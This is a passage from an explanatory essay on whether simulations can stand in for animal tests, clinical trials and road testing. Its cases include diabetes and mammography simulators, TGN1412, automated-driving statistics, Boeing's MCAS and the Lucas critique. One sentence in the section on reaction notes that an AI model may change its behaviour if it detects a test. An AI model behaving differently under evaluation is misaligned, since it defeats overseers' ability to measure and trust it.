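An artificial pancreas is a glucose sensor and an insulin pump connected by software that decides how much insulin to give. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so developers used to test the software on animals before trying it on people with type 1 diabetes. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials.

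The UVA/Padova simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its equations cover digestion, glucose and insulin, and it also simulates sensor and pump errors. According to *Diabetes Technology*, it can simulate a day of automatic control in less than two seconds, so developers can try unusual meals and extreme patients that they would never risk in a clinic. Its developers later reported that six control algorithms had reached clinical practice, two of which had clearance in both the United States and Europe.

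The simulator did this without modeling two important effects of the time of day. People's response to insulin varies over the day, and glucose often rises around dawn. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the 2008 and 2013 versions included neither effect, so a virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast and dinner had the same glucose curve both times. The 2017 version added both.

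The omission mattered less than it might have because the software measures glucose repeatedly and corrects its dose, so it can compensate for some errors in the model. A fixed dose calculated from the same model would not have this protection. The simulator also replaced only a step before the human trials. Doctors still tested the algorithms on people before general use, and *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients.

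Researchers have since used the model for other questions, which need their own evidence. In a 2023 study of two fast-acting insulins, the simulated insulin levels matched laboratory measurements, but Balmus and colleagues note that the model had been calibrated on those same measurements. The match therefore did not validate the model for the new insulins.

### Breast imaging: repeating a trial

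Ordinary digital mammography produces a flat X-ray image of the breast. Tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and combines them into a three-dimensional image. Siemens supported its FDA application with a trial in which women had both kinds of scan, and so received two doses of radiation. The trial took about four years, and 31 radiologists read images from 326 women.

In a project called VICTRE, FDA scientists then repeated the comparison without any patients. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) describes how they generated 2,986 virtual breasts of varying size and density, put simulated cancers into about two-thirds of them, and compressed each breast as a real scanner would. They then calculated the paths of X-rays through the tissue, and thirty computer programs read the resulting images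 in place of the radiologists.

Both trials measured performance by the area under a curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen image with a cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1.

| Lesions | Trial | Mammography | Tomosynthesis | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Simulated | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 (0.006) |
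| All | Human | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 (0.017) |
| Masses | Simulated | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 (0.008) |
| Masses | Human | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcium specks | Simulated | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 (0.004) |
| Calcium specks | Human | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 (0.032) |

The overall result is impressive. The team had adjusted the virtual cancers until mammography performed about as well as in published studies, so the mammography score partly reflects calibration. But they finalized the models before looking at how tomosynthesis performed, so the difference between the two methods was a real prediction.

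The results for specks of calcium, which can be an early sign of cancer, are much less reassuring because tomosynthesis did better in the simulation and worse in the human trial. Badano and colleagues call the two trials consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with specks in both, but the results for specks would have led a regulator to opposite conclusions. The human trial had only 29 such lesions, so its result could be due to chance. But the differences measured in the two trials are 0.074 apart, which is more than twice the standard error.

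One possible explanation is that the virtual patients kept perfectly still. Real patients move slightly, which can blur a speck a fraction of a millimetre wide. The simulation also used one shape for each type of lesion and gave the computer readers the locations to check, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole image. X-ray physics was the best-understood part of the model, and most of the doubtful assumptions were about patients and readers.

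VICTRE did not replace any part of the Siemens trial, which had already finished. Badano and colleagues say such simulations should complement human trials and make them smaller. They estimate that theirs needed a third of the resources. VICTRE addressed only whether readers could detect lesions, which does not establish that women benefit from the scans. In 2024, Pathmanathan and colleagues reported that a trial comparing the two imaging methods in more than 100,000 patients was still under way.

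### Brain aneurysms: the right total

An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery. Surgeons can treat some aneurysms in the brain with a flow diverter, a tube of fine mesh that they place inside the artery across the bulge's opening. The mesh slows the blood in the bulge until it clots and seals the aneurysm off.

Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues (2021), in *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights*, tested this treatment in computer simulations of 82 arteries reconstructed from patients' scans. They simulated each artery at both normal and high blood pressure, making 164 virtual patients. They counted a treatment as successful if it reduced the average speed of blood in the aneurysm by more than 35%.

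The success rate was 82.9% with normal blood pressure and 67.1% with high blood pressure, or 75% overall. About half the patients in three earlier clinical trials had high blood pressure, so the overall figure is the fairest comparison. In those trials, 74% of aneurysms had closed at six months, 75% at about eight months and 77% at a year.

The agreement is close, but it depends partly on which follow-up date one chooses. In the trial that reported 74% at six months, the figure was 87% at one year and 95% at five years. The simulation calculated blood flow just after treatment and had no equivalent of those later dates. The trial's aneurysms were also twice as wide on average as the simulation's, and nearly all its patients received more than one device, while every virtual patient received one.

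Matching totals also do not show whether the model was right about individuals. If 75 of 100 real aneurysms close and the model predicts 75 closures, it could still be wrong about as many as 50 patients, 25 whose aneurysms it wrongly predicted would close and 25 whose aneurysms it wrongly predicted would stay open. Sarrami-Foroushani and colleagues could not check this, because the people whose scans they used had not received flow diverters.

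The main weakness is that the simulated trial measured blood flow, while aneurysms close by clotting. The 35% threshold came from a study of just 12 aneurysms, and the team simulated clotting in only four virtual patients. Two other measures of flow gave success rates of 78% and 83%, so the overall success rate does not depend much on the exact threshold. But all three measures assume that slower blood leads to a lasting clot.

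The study was more useful for identifying who might not benefit. The simulation could repeat the treatment on the same aneurysm at two different blood pressures, which is impossible in a real patient. High blood pressure lowered the simulated success rate by 16 percentage points. The earlier trials had not reported this effect, so it is a hypothesis that doctors can test. The simulation has not yet replaced any animal or human test.

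Simulation could replace part of a trial if statisticians counted virtual patients as limited prior evidence. A trial that needed 300 patients might count its model as equivalent to 60 of them and recruit 240. If the first real results differed from the model's predictions, the statisticians could give the model less weight and recruit more people. Badano and colleagues cite work on medical implants in which this kind of design made trials smaller and shorter.

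### TGN1412: a missing mechanism

A laboratory animal is also a model, and it can fail for the same reason as a computer model. TGN1412 was an antibody meant to treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. It activated T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. In mice, such antibodies mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system.

The developers had good reason to test it on monkeys next. *TGN1412* explains that the part of CD28 outside the cell, where the antibody attaches, is identical in these monkeys and in humans. The monkeys received up to 50 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times the planned human dose, without apparent harm.

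On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the drug at about the same time. Their immune systems released a flood of inflammatory signals, and all six were in intensive care within 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. They all survived, some with permanent injuries.

Investigators ruled out contamination. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that researchers then sequenced the receptor in 25 monkeys and confirmed that its binding site was the same as in humans. But the monkeys' T cells did not show the rise in calcium that signals activation in human T cells. A likely explanation, found only in 2010, is that human effector memory T cells, which release inflammatory signals quickly, carry CD28 and the monkeys' do not. Some of the mechanism is still uncertain. *Living in LALA land?* argues that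 researchers underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which attaches to different receptors.

The 500-fold safety margin gave no protection because the dangerous response could not occur in the monkeys at any dose. A virtual patient without CD28 on those cells would also have made the drug look safe, and researchers could not have known to include CD28 there. They had checked the similarity they knew about, which was between the human and monkey binding sites.

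The FDA uses the case to argue for laboratory tests on human blood and immune cells, which it says can now predict such reactions. The evidence for this is mixed. Tests on whole human blood predict the TGN1412 reaction poorly, according to a paper the agency cites. Other arrangements of human cells do better, so a test needs to reproduce the conditions that trigger the response as well as use human material.

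### What the law now allows

In 2022, the US Congress removed the requirement to test drugs on animals before human trials and explicitly allowed computer models as an alternative. The FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* in April 2025. The roadmap starts with antibodies and aims to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. The agency expects computer models to help choose the first human dose and to justify skipping some animal studies.

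The changes so far are more modest. Draft guidance from December 2025 would let developers of many antibodies replace a six-month primate study with a three-month one and an assessment of other evidence. In March 2026, the FDA published draft principles for validating alternatives to animal tests. Like its guidance on device models, these principles start from the context of use. Fierce Biotech's *House passes bill directing FDA to update animal testing rules* quotes the drug company Vanda's complaint that the draft had no clear example of an alternative that fully replaced an animal test. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) acknowledges that no validated alternatives exist yet for testing long-term toxicity or harm to a developing fetus.

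On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule does not ban animal studies or change how much evidence a developer needs, and the agency said it would withdraw the rule if it received significant objections. By July, both chambers of Congress had passed versions of a bill ordering the FDA to update these regulations, but the Senate still had to approve the House's text.

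The European Medicines Agency has advised companies on new methods, including simulation, through a formal procedure since about 2008. In January 2026, European, American and other regulators adopted ICH M15, the first international guideline on using models in drug development. Under the guideline, developers assess how far their plan departs from what regulators normally expect. Balmus and colleagues point out that replacing a clinical trial with virtual patients is a large departure by definition. They found no dedicated route for approving drugs through simulated trials, and they describe no new drug approved with simulation as the only evidence that it worked.

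Regulators have come closest to accepting simulation in place of trials for drugs that already had human evidence. In 2020 the FDA allowed doctors to give the cancer drug pembrolizumab every six weeks instead of every three, based mainly on models of its concentration in the blood and the response to it. Years of trials had already shown that the drug worked. Since 2002 the FDA has also been able to approve treatments for threats such as anthrax based on evidence that they work in animals, because deliberately infecting people would be unethical. It still requires human safety data and a reasonably good understanding of the mechanism.

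### Why animals are easier to replace than patients

A simulation that replaces an animal test only has to be at least as informative as that test, which can be a low standard. The FDA often points out that more than 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval, though this figure exaggerates the weakness of animal tests. Many of those drugs fail for lack of benefit, and the figure leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests stopped. Still, the heart-rhythm study shows that a simulation can outperform an animal test on a specific question.

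The human trials that follow also catch some of the simulation's mistakes. Suppose 100 dangerous drugs are in development, an animal test detects 75 of them, and a better simulation detects 89. If human trials then detect nine-tenths of the rest, the number that reach the public is:

| Tests used | Dangerous drugs reaching the public |
|---|---|
| Animals, then human trials | 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 |
| Simulation, then human trials | 11 × 0.1 = 1.1 |
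| Simulation alone | 11 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a simulation can be clearly better than animal tests and still be a poor replacement for human trials. Human trials, however, may hurt volunteers before they reveal that a drug is dangerous. Investigators can limit this harm by starting with a very small dose and treating one person at a time. If the TGN1412 team had waited a day after dosing the first volunteer, the other five would probably have been spared.

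Efficacy is even harder to simulate, because it requires a model of the disease and of everything the drug does to it over months or years. The SIRIUS project is attempting this for inclisiran, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Using 204,691 virtual patients, it predicted that the drug would reduce major cardiovascular events by 25.2% over five years compared with a placebo. The team made the prediction while the clinical trials were running, so the tr
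ial results can test it. Regulators had already approved inclisiran for lowering cholesterol, and no approval decision depended on the simulation.

Real patients also forget doses, take other medicines and stop treatment when they feel better. Balmus and colleagues note that the simulated trials they reviewed did not cover this behaviour. A drug could therefore work as its model predicts in everyone who takes it correctly and still help far fewer people than the simulation suggests.

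## Catching rare failures: automated driving and the arithmetic of testing

A clinical trial with 300 patients will almost certainly reveal a side effect that harms one person in ten. If a side effect harms one person in 10,000, the trial has only a 3% chance of including even one case, though the drug could injure hundreds of people once millions take it. On the fourth condition, rarity, simulation may therefore do better than the live trial it replaces.

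Automated driving is the best-studied example. In the United States, about 1.1 people die on the road for every 100 million miles driven. Deaths are so rare per mile that a test fleet might drive for years without killing anyone, even if its cars were several times as dangerous as human drivers.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a technology has an unknown chance *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. All *n* trials succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record is evidence against any value of *p* that would have made such a record unlikely, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The largest failure rate that a clean record cannot rule out is then the solution of:

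(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. It gives the "almost 2%" for the pacemaker trial in which none of 156 patients had complications, since 3/156 is 1.9%. The 59 runs of a reactor code come from the same arithmetic.

The rule also works for hours of operation. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To support that figure through testing, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still take 342 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Engineers would also want to fix the fault, and they would then be testing a different system.

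Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for a way to avoid this much testing and did not find one. Some engineers extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but this also takes far too much testing. Others have several teams write the same program separately, so that if one version fails, another may still work. But the versions, like the backup generators at Fukushima, may not fail independently. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and confirming that two versions are independent enough would take as much testing as confirming directly that the software is reliable.

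Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for *t* hours without failing. Her probability that it will survive another *s* hours is:

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A million failure-free hours therefore give her even odds of another million, but only about a 0.1% chance of a billion. She can be more confident if she starts with good reasons to expect reliability, such as a simple design or a long record with similar systems, but it is hard to show that those reasons justify a number as extreme as one in a billion.

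Engineering practice does not yet fully reflect this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a leading international standard for safety-related electronics highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, although it also states that the reliability required at that level is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Driving hundreds of millions of miles

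The safety target for cars is much easier to demonstrate than the one for airliners, but a test fleet still cannot drive enough miles to do it. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death.

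That distance is only the minimum. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would be expected to kill three people over it, so it would have a 5% chance of passing. To have an 80% chance, it would have to be about 13 times as safe as a human driver.

A more useful test would estimate the death rate, which requires some deaths. If a fleet has *k* fatal crashes, chance alone can shift the count by about 1.96√*k* in either direction. Estimating the rate to within 20% therefore requires 1.96/√*k* = 0.2, which means 96 fatal crashes and about 8.8 billion miles.

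Injuries are far more common. RAND gave Congress a figure of 78 per 100 million miles for 2015, about 70 times the death rate. The table compares the two for a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour:

| What the fleet must show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than human, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
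| Injury rate no higher than human, with no injuries | 3.8 million | 2 months |
| Injury rate to within 20% | 123 million | 5.6 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Their calculation also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles customers will drive, and that the software stays the same throughout. Developers update their software often. If only part of it changes, the old miles presumably still provide some evidence, but there is no agreed way to decide how much.

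### Replaying crashes and listing scenarios

Simulation lets engineers start with a dangerous situation instead of waiting a long time for one to occur. The simplest method is to reconstruct past crashes. Scanlon and colleagues (2021), at the robotaxi company Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, a suburb where the company was operating. They then reran the crashes with Waymo's software in place of a human driver.

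The team first gave the software the role of the driver who had started the crash. It avoided all 52 crashes, which is unsurprising because it is designed to obey speed limits and red lights and cannot be impaired by alcohol. The team then gave it the role of the other driver, which was a harder test. In 39 such simulations, it avoided 32 crashes and made 4 less severe. The outcome did not change in the remaining 3, in which another vehicle struck the Waymo from behind.

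The company tested its own software in its own simulator, but the larger limitation is that all 72 crashes came from human driving. If human drivers have 100 crashes and the software would have avoided 90 of them, it is safer only if it causes fewer than 90 new ones, and reconstructions of human crashes can't show how many it would cause.

Developers therefore also build libraries of scenarios, including some that may never have ended in a crash. A typical entry is the cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. If that car is 15 metres away and 10 metres per second slower, the automated car has 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Engineers vary the gap, the speeds, the weather and other conditions. Six conditions with ten values each produce a million versions of one scenario, which engineers can feasibly run on computers but not on a test track.

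A scenario library can reveal a car's weaknesses, but the pass rate doesn't measure how often the car would crash. A car that fails 1% of the scenarios may be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how often those scenarios occur on real roads.

### Making danger common

*Importance sampling* combines the two. Engineers make dangerous events much more common in the simulation than they are on the road, then give each resulting crash less weight to compensate. If an event has probability *f* on the road and *g* in the simulation, each crash it causes counts as *f*/*g* of a crash. With *n* runs, the estimated crash rate is:

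(1/*n*) × (sum of *f*/*g* over all runs that end in a crash)

Suppose a car meets a dangerous cut-in once in every 10,000 encounters with other vehicles. It crashes in 2% of those cut-ins and never in any other encounter, so its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.02, or 2 crashes per million encounters. An engineer who simulated ordinary traffic would need 50 million encounters to see about 100 crashes.

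Instead, she makes half of the encounters dangerous and runs 10,000 of them. About 5,000 are dangerous cut-ins, and 2% of these, or 100, end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is:

100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000002

That is again 2 per million, with about the same statistical precision, from one five-thousandth of the runs.

The method depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes once in every million ordinary encounters, which raises its true rate to 3 per million. The engineer simulates only 5,000 ordinary encounters, so she will almost certainly see no such crash and will report a rate that is a third too low. In the unlikely event that she does see one, its weight is about 2 rather than 0.0002, and the resulting hundredfold jump in her estimate is a useful warning.

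Real traffic is much harder than this example because a crash can depend on what several drivers do over many seconds, and the weights for all those decisions multiply. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to handle this. Most moments in recorded traffic are harmless and tell us almost nothing about crashes, so the team cut them from the training data and joined up the critical ones. The simulated drivers learned when a hazardous manoeuvre would be most informative, and otherwise drove normally.

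Feng and colleagues then tested a real automated car on two tracks, one like a highway and one like a city. As the car drove, its software received signals about simulated vehicles around it. They reported that their method evaluated safety 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary simulated traffic. At that rate, a test that required 275 million miles would require between 2,750 and 275,000.

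The team also claimed that the method is unbiased, which is true in the narrow sense that it should produce the same result as a very long run of the same simulated traffic. The method's speed does not help establish whether that traffic resembles traffic on a real street.

### When the assumed traffic is wrong

In the invented example, the figure of one dangerous cut-in per 10,000 encounters came from outside the simulation. If the real frequency is three times as high, the real crash rate is three times the engineer's estimate. The estimate could be too low by the same factor if the simulated drivers cut in and hold their speed while real ones cut in and brake, because the car might then crash in 6% of dangerous cut-ins instead of 2%.

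Engineers can check these assumptions against recordings of traffic, though severe events are rare in the recordings too. Yan and colleagues (2023), from the same research group as Feng, built a traffic model of a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and compared it with real data on both crashes and ordinary driving. The simulated crashes were realistic in frequency and type. The result is encouraging, but each new kind of road would need a similar comparison.

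Nobody assigns a frequency to an unlisted hazard, so it adds nothing to the estimate. Suppose the car also meets such a hazard once in every 100,000 encounters and crashes in half of those cases. That adds 5 crashes per million encounters, so the true rate is 7 per million rather than the estimated 2.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 involved such a hazard. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Any scenario library would include a pedestrian in front of the car, but a simulation that ended at impact would have missed the dragging, which made this crash so damaging to Cruise. California suspended the company's permit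 to operate without drivers three weeks later.

### What regulators ask for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Tests may combine simulation, a track and public roads, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests of situations such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle or a car cutting in.

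Manufacturers that use simulation must also justify its use in a "simulation handbook". The handbook covers verification, validation and uncertainty, much like a medical device submission, and the manufacturer must add safety margins for any remaining uncertainty. As at NASA and the FDA, riskier uses of a model receive closer scrutiny.

The rules require the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that its simulation will perform the same way in scenarios it has not validated. No choice of scenarios can guarantee that, as the engineers who used Crater outside its tested range discovered. A more realistic provision in the same rules requires the assessment to define the limits within which the simulation may support an approval.

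Physical tests also cannot show that the vehicle meets the Commission's requirement to be no riskier overall than a manually driven one in comparable service. A vehicle that passed 100 different collision tests could still fail in 3% of such encounters, by the rule of three. The tests can expose an incompetent system, but they provide almost no evidence of whether a competent one is safer than a human driver.

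EU rules also require manufacturers, after approval, to report serious crashes without delay and to send the authority a yearly report on their vehicles' safety on the road. The EU has also limited the number of vehicles, with approval under the small-series scheme allowing at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year, according to the *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). In March 2026, the Commission began to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres per hour.

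The limit in effect creates a staged release. In a rough calculation, 1,500 vehicles each driving 40,000 miles a year would cover 60 million miles. At American rates, human drivers would injure about 47 people over that distance and kill fewer than one. A year of driving could therefore show the EU an unusually high or low injury rate, but not whether the vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

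#### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The manufacturers' simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, as they must in the EU.

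The forum approved two texts with different legal effects. One is a global technical regulation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each participating country must then start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and can decline if it gives its reasons. The other is a draft regulation on vehicle approvals, provisionally numbered 185. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to this draft. If no more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News expected the new rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

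Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

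This approach makes sense because no affordable set of fixed tests could establish a death rate. It also relies heavily on the manufacturer, who writes the safety case, and on the competence of whoever assesses it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

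### What the fleets have shown

Driverless fleets have now covered enough miles to check some of the earlier claims from simulation. Waymo, which publishes the most data, had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its crash rates over those miles with human crash rates in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

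At the national rate, human drivers would have injured about 44 people over that distance, so a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance. The comparison could still be unfair, because analysts have to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers don't report and adjust for the streets where Waymo operates. These choices matter least for serious crashes, which people nearly always report, but serious crashes are also the rarest.

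Insurance claims provide a partly independent check. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found two injury claims, compared with the 26 they would have expected from human drivers. An insurer has its own reasons to get such numbers right, but Waymo took part in this study too.

The record is still too short to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about 1.4 people over that distance. Two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, both after another road user ran into a Waymo that had stopped. Two deaths are compatible with a rate anywhere from about a sixth of the human rate to five times the human rate. The circumstances of the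 crashes are more informative than the count, and they match the one type of crash that the software could not prevent in the Chandler reconstructions.

The large reduction at intersections also roughly agrees with those reconstructions, in which the software avoided most crashes that another driver had started. However, the simulations covered fatal crashes in one suburb, while the later data covers mostly minor injuries in several cities, with newer software. Still, dismissing the 2021 results as a company's flattering view of itself would have been too pessimistic.

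The fleets have also had problems that nobody could have predicted from any collection of human crashes. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 after cars drove into gates and chains at low speed, and again after cars passed school buses stopped for children. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco that December, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Such requests are routine individually, but that evening so many cars sent them at about the same time that the replies came too slowly to keep the cars moving.

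## People who react: pilots, markets and societies

The fifth condition, reaction, is that the people and technology involved behave the same way in the simulation as in use. A heat shield always meets this condition because it cannot respond to being tested, but an AI model may change its behaviour if it detects a test. People respond to what they see and hear, to what they expect to happen and to one another, so a simulation can get their behaviour wrong even when its physics is right.

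### Pilots and a faulty sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had software called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the new, larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. If a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. On both flights a sensor falsely showed too steep an angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down.

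Boeing had considered this hazard. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Boeing put pilots in a flight simulator and moved the simulated stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots could see a wheel turning beside them, feel the controls get heavier and watch the nose drop. Following guidance from the US aircraft regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise the problem, counter it at once without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore rated the hazard "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and that rating set the safety requirements for the system.

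Boeing's simulator tests left out the faulty sensor and moved the stabiliser directly, because Boeing wanted to study the pilots' response whatever the cause. In the real aircraft, the false reading that moved the stabiliser also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook, which normally means the aircraft is about to stall, and alerts reported that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots in the simulator never had to work out which of several procedures to follow while dealing with these warnings.

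Three crews encountered the fault, and each responded differently. On the flight before the Indonesian crash, the captain noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and switched off its motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and landed safely. On the next flight, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman, said "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

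The mistake was about the pilots, so a better aerodynamic model would not have helped. If the sensor fault occurs once in a million flights and one crew in a thousand fails to recover from it, there is one crash per billion flights. If two crews in three fail to recover, the crash rate is about 670 times as high, with the same aerodynamics. Three flights are far too few to estimate the real proportion, but enough to rule out the assumption that nearly every crew would recover.

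A better simulation could have helped, though. If Boeing had simulated the fault at the sensor, the other warnings would have followed, and real pilots would have had to deal with them. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already pointed out in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

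Putting people in the simulator only partly solves the problem. A pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong and knows she will survive it, so she probably performs better than an airline crew would on an ordinary flight. Manufacturers can narrow the gap by recruiting airline pilots and not telling them which fault is coming.

### A population that plans ahead

A pilot reacts to a fault after it happens, but people often react to a government policy before it takes effect, or because they expect it to end. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such reactions made the economic simulations of his time useless for comparing policies, even if they forecast the next few months well.

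Those simulations had roughly this form:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

The state of the economy next year, *y*ₜ₊₁, depends on its state this year, on policy *x*, on random shocks *ε*, and on parameters *θ* that describe how people spend, invest and set prices. Economists estimated *θ* from past data, then changed *x* to see what a new policy would do. Lucas objected that people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, so changing *x* also changes *θ*.

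Suppose, for example, that output rises half a percent above normal for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what businesses expect, because sellers mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods. Inflation has averaged 2% for years, and businesses expect 2%. Whenever it has reached 4%, output has been 1% above normal. An economist who fits a line to this record may conclude that the government can raise output by 1% permanently by keeping inflation at 4%. But once businesses expect 4%, output returns to normal. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows a model in Lucas's paper.

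Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be, using a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The leading study of these credits treated them as permanent, although governments often want a temporary credit so that companies will invest during a slump. Take a machine that costs $100 and a credit of 10%. With Lucas's figures, the machine loses 15% of its value each year and money costs 14% a year. The cost of having the machine for a year is its price plus interest, minus the value of what is left, which depends on the price of new machines next year:

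| Tax credit | Price plus interest | Value left after a year | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and none expected | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| This year only | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |
| None now, one-in-five chance next year | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by $2.90. If the credit instead lasts one year at a time and has a one-in-five chance of returning in any year without it, its arrival lowers the cost by $13.10, from $30.70 to $17.60. That is 4.5 times as much, and in Lucas's model investment responds in proportion. He thought the real ratio was probably somewhat smaller, since companies can't adjust their equipment immediately. Still, an economist with a perfect record of how companies responded to permanent credits could underestimate their response to a temporary one by a factor of several.

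Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of a policy if the government announced it as a rule that people understood, because they could then work out how people would plan around it. Other economists think the old relations also remain useful for small changes in policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites their argument that the public would take a long time to notice such a change and adjust its behaviour. Lucas had already rejected a version of this argument, because an openly temporary tax changes people's spending at once. Both points can be right, since few people will notice a slight change in how a central bank sets interest rates, but a company about to buy a machine will notice a tax credit with an expiry date.

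### Simulated people

Following Lucas's advice requires a theory of how people decide, and most such theories are much simpler than real people. Some researchers now use large language models instead, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, including much that people have written about their own lives and opinions. The researcher describes a person to the model and asks it to answer questions as that person would.

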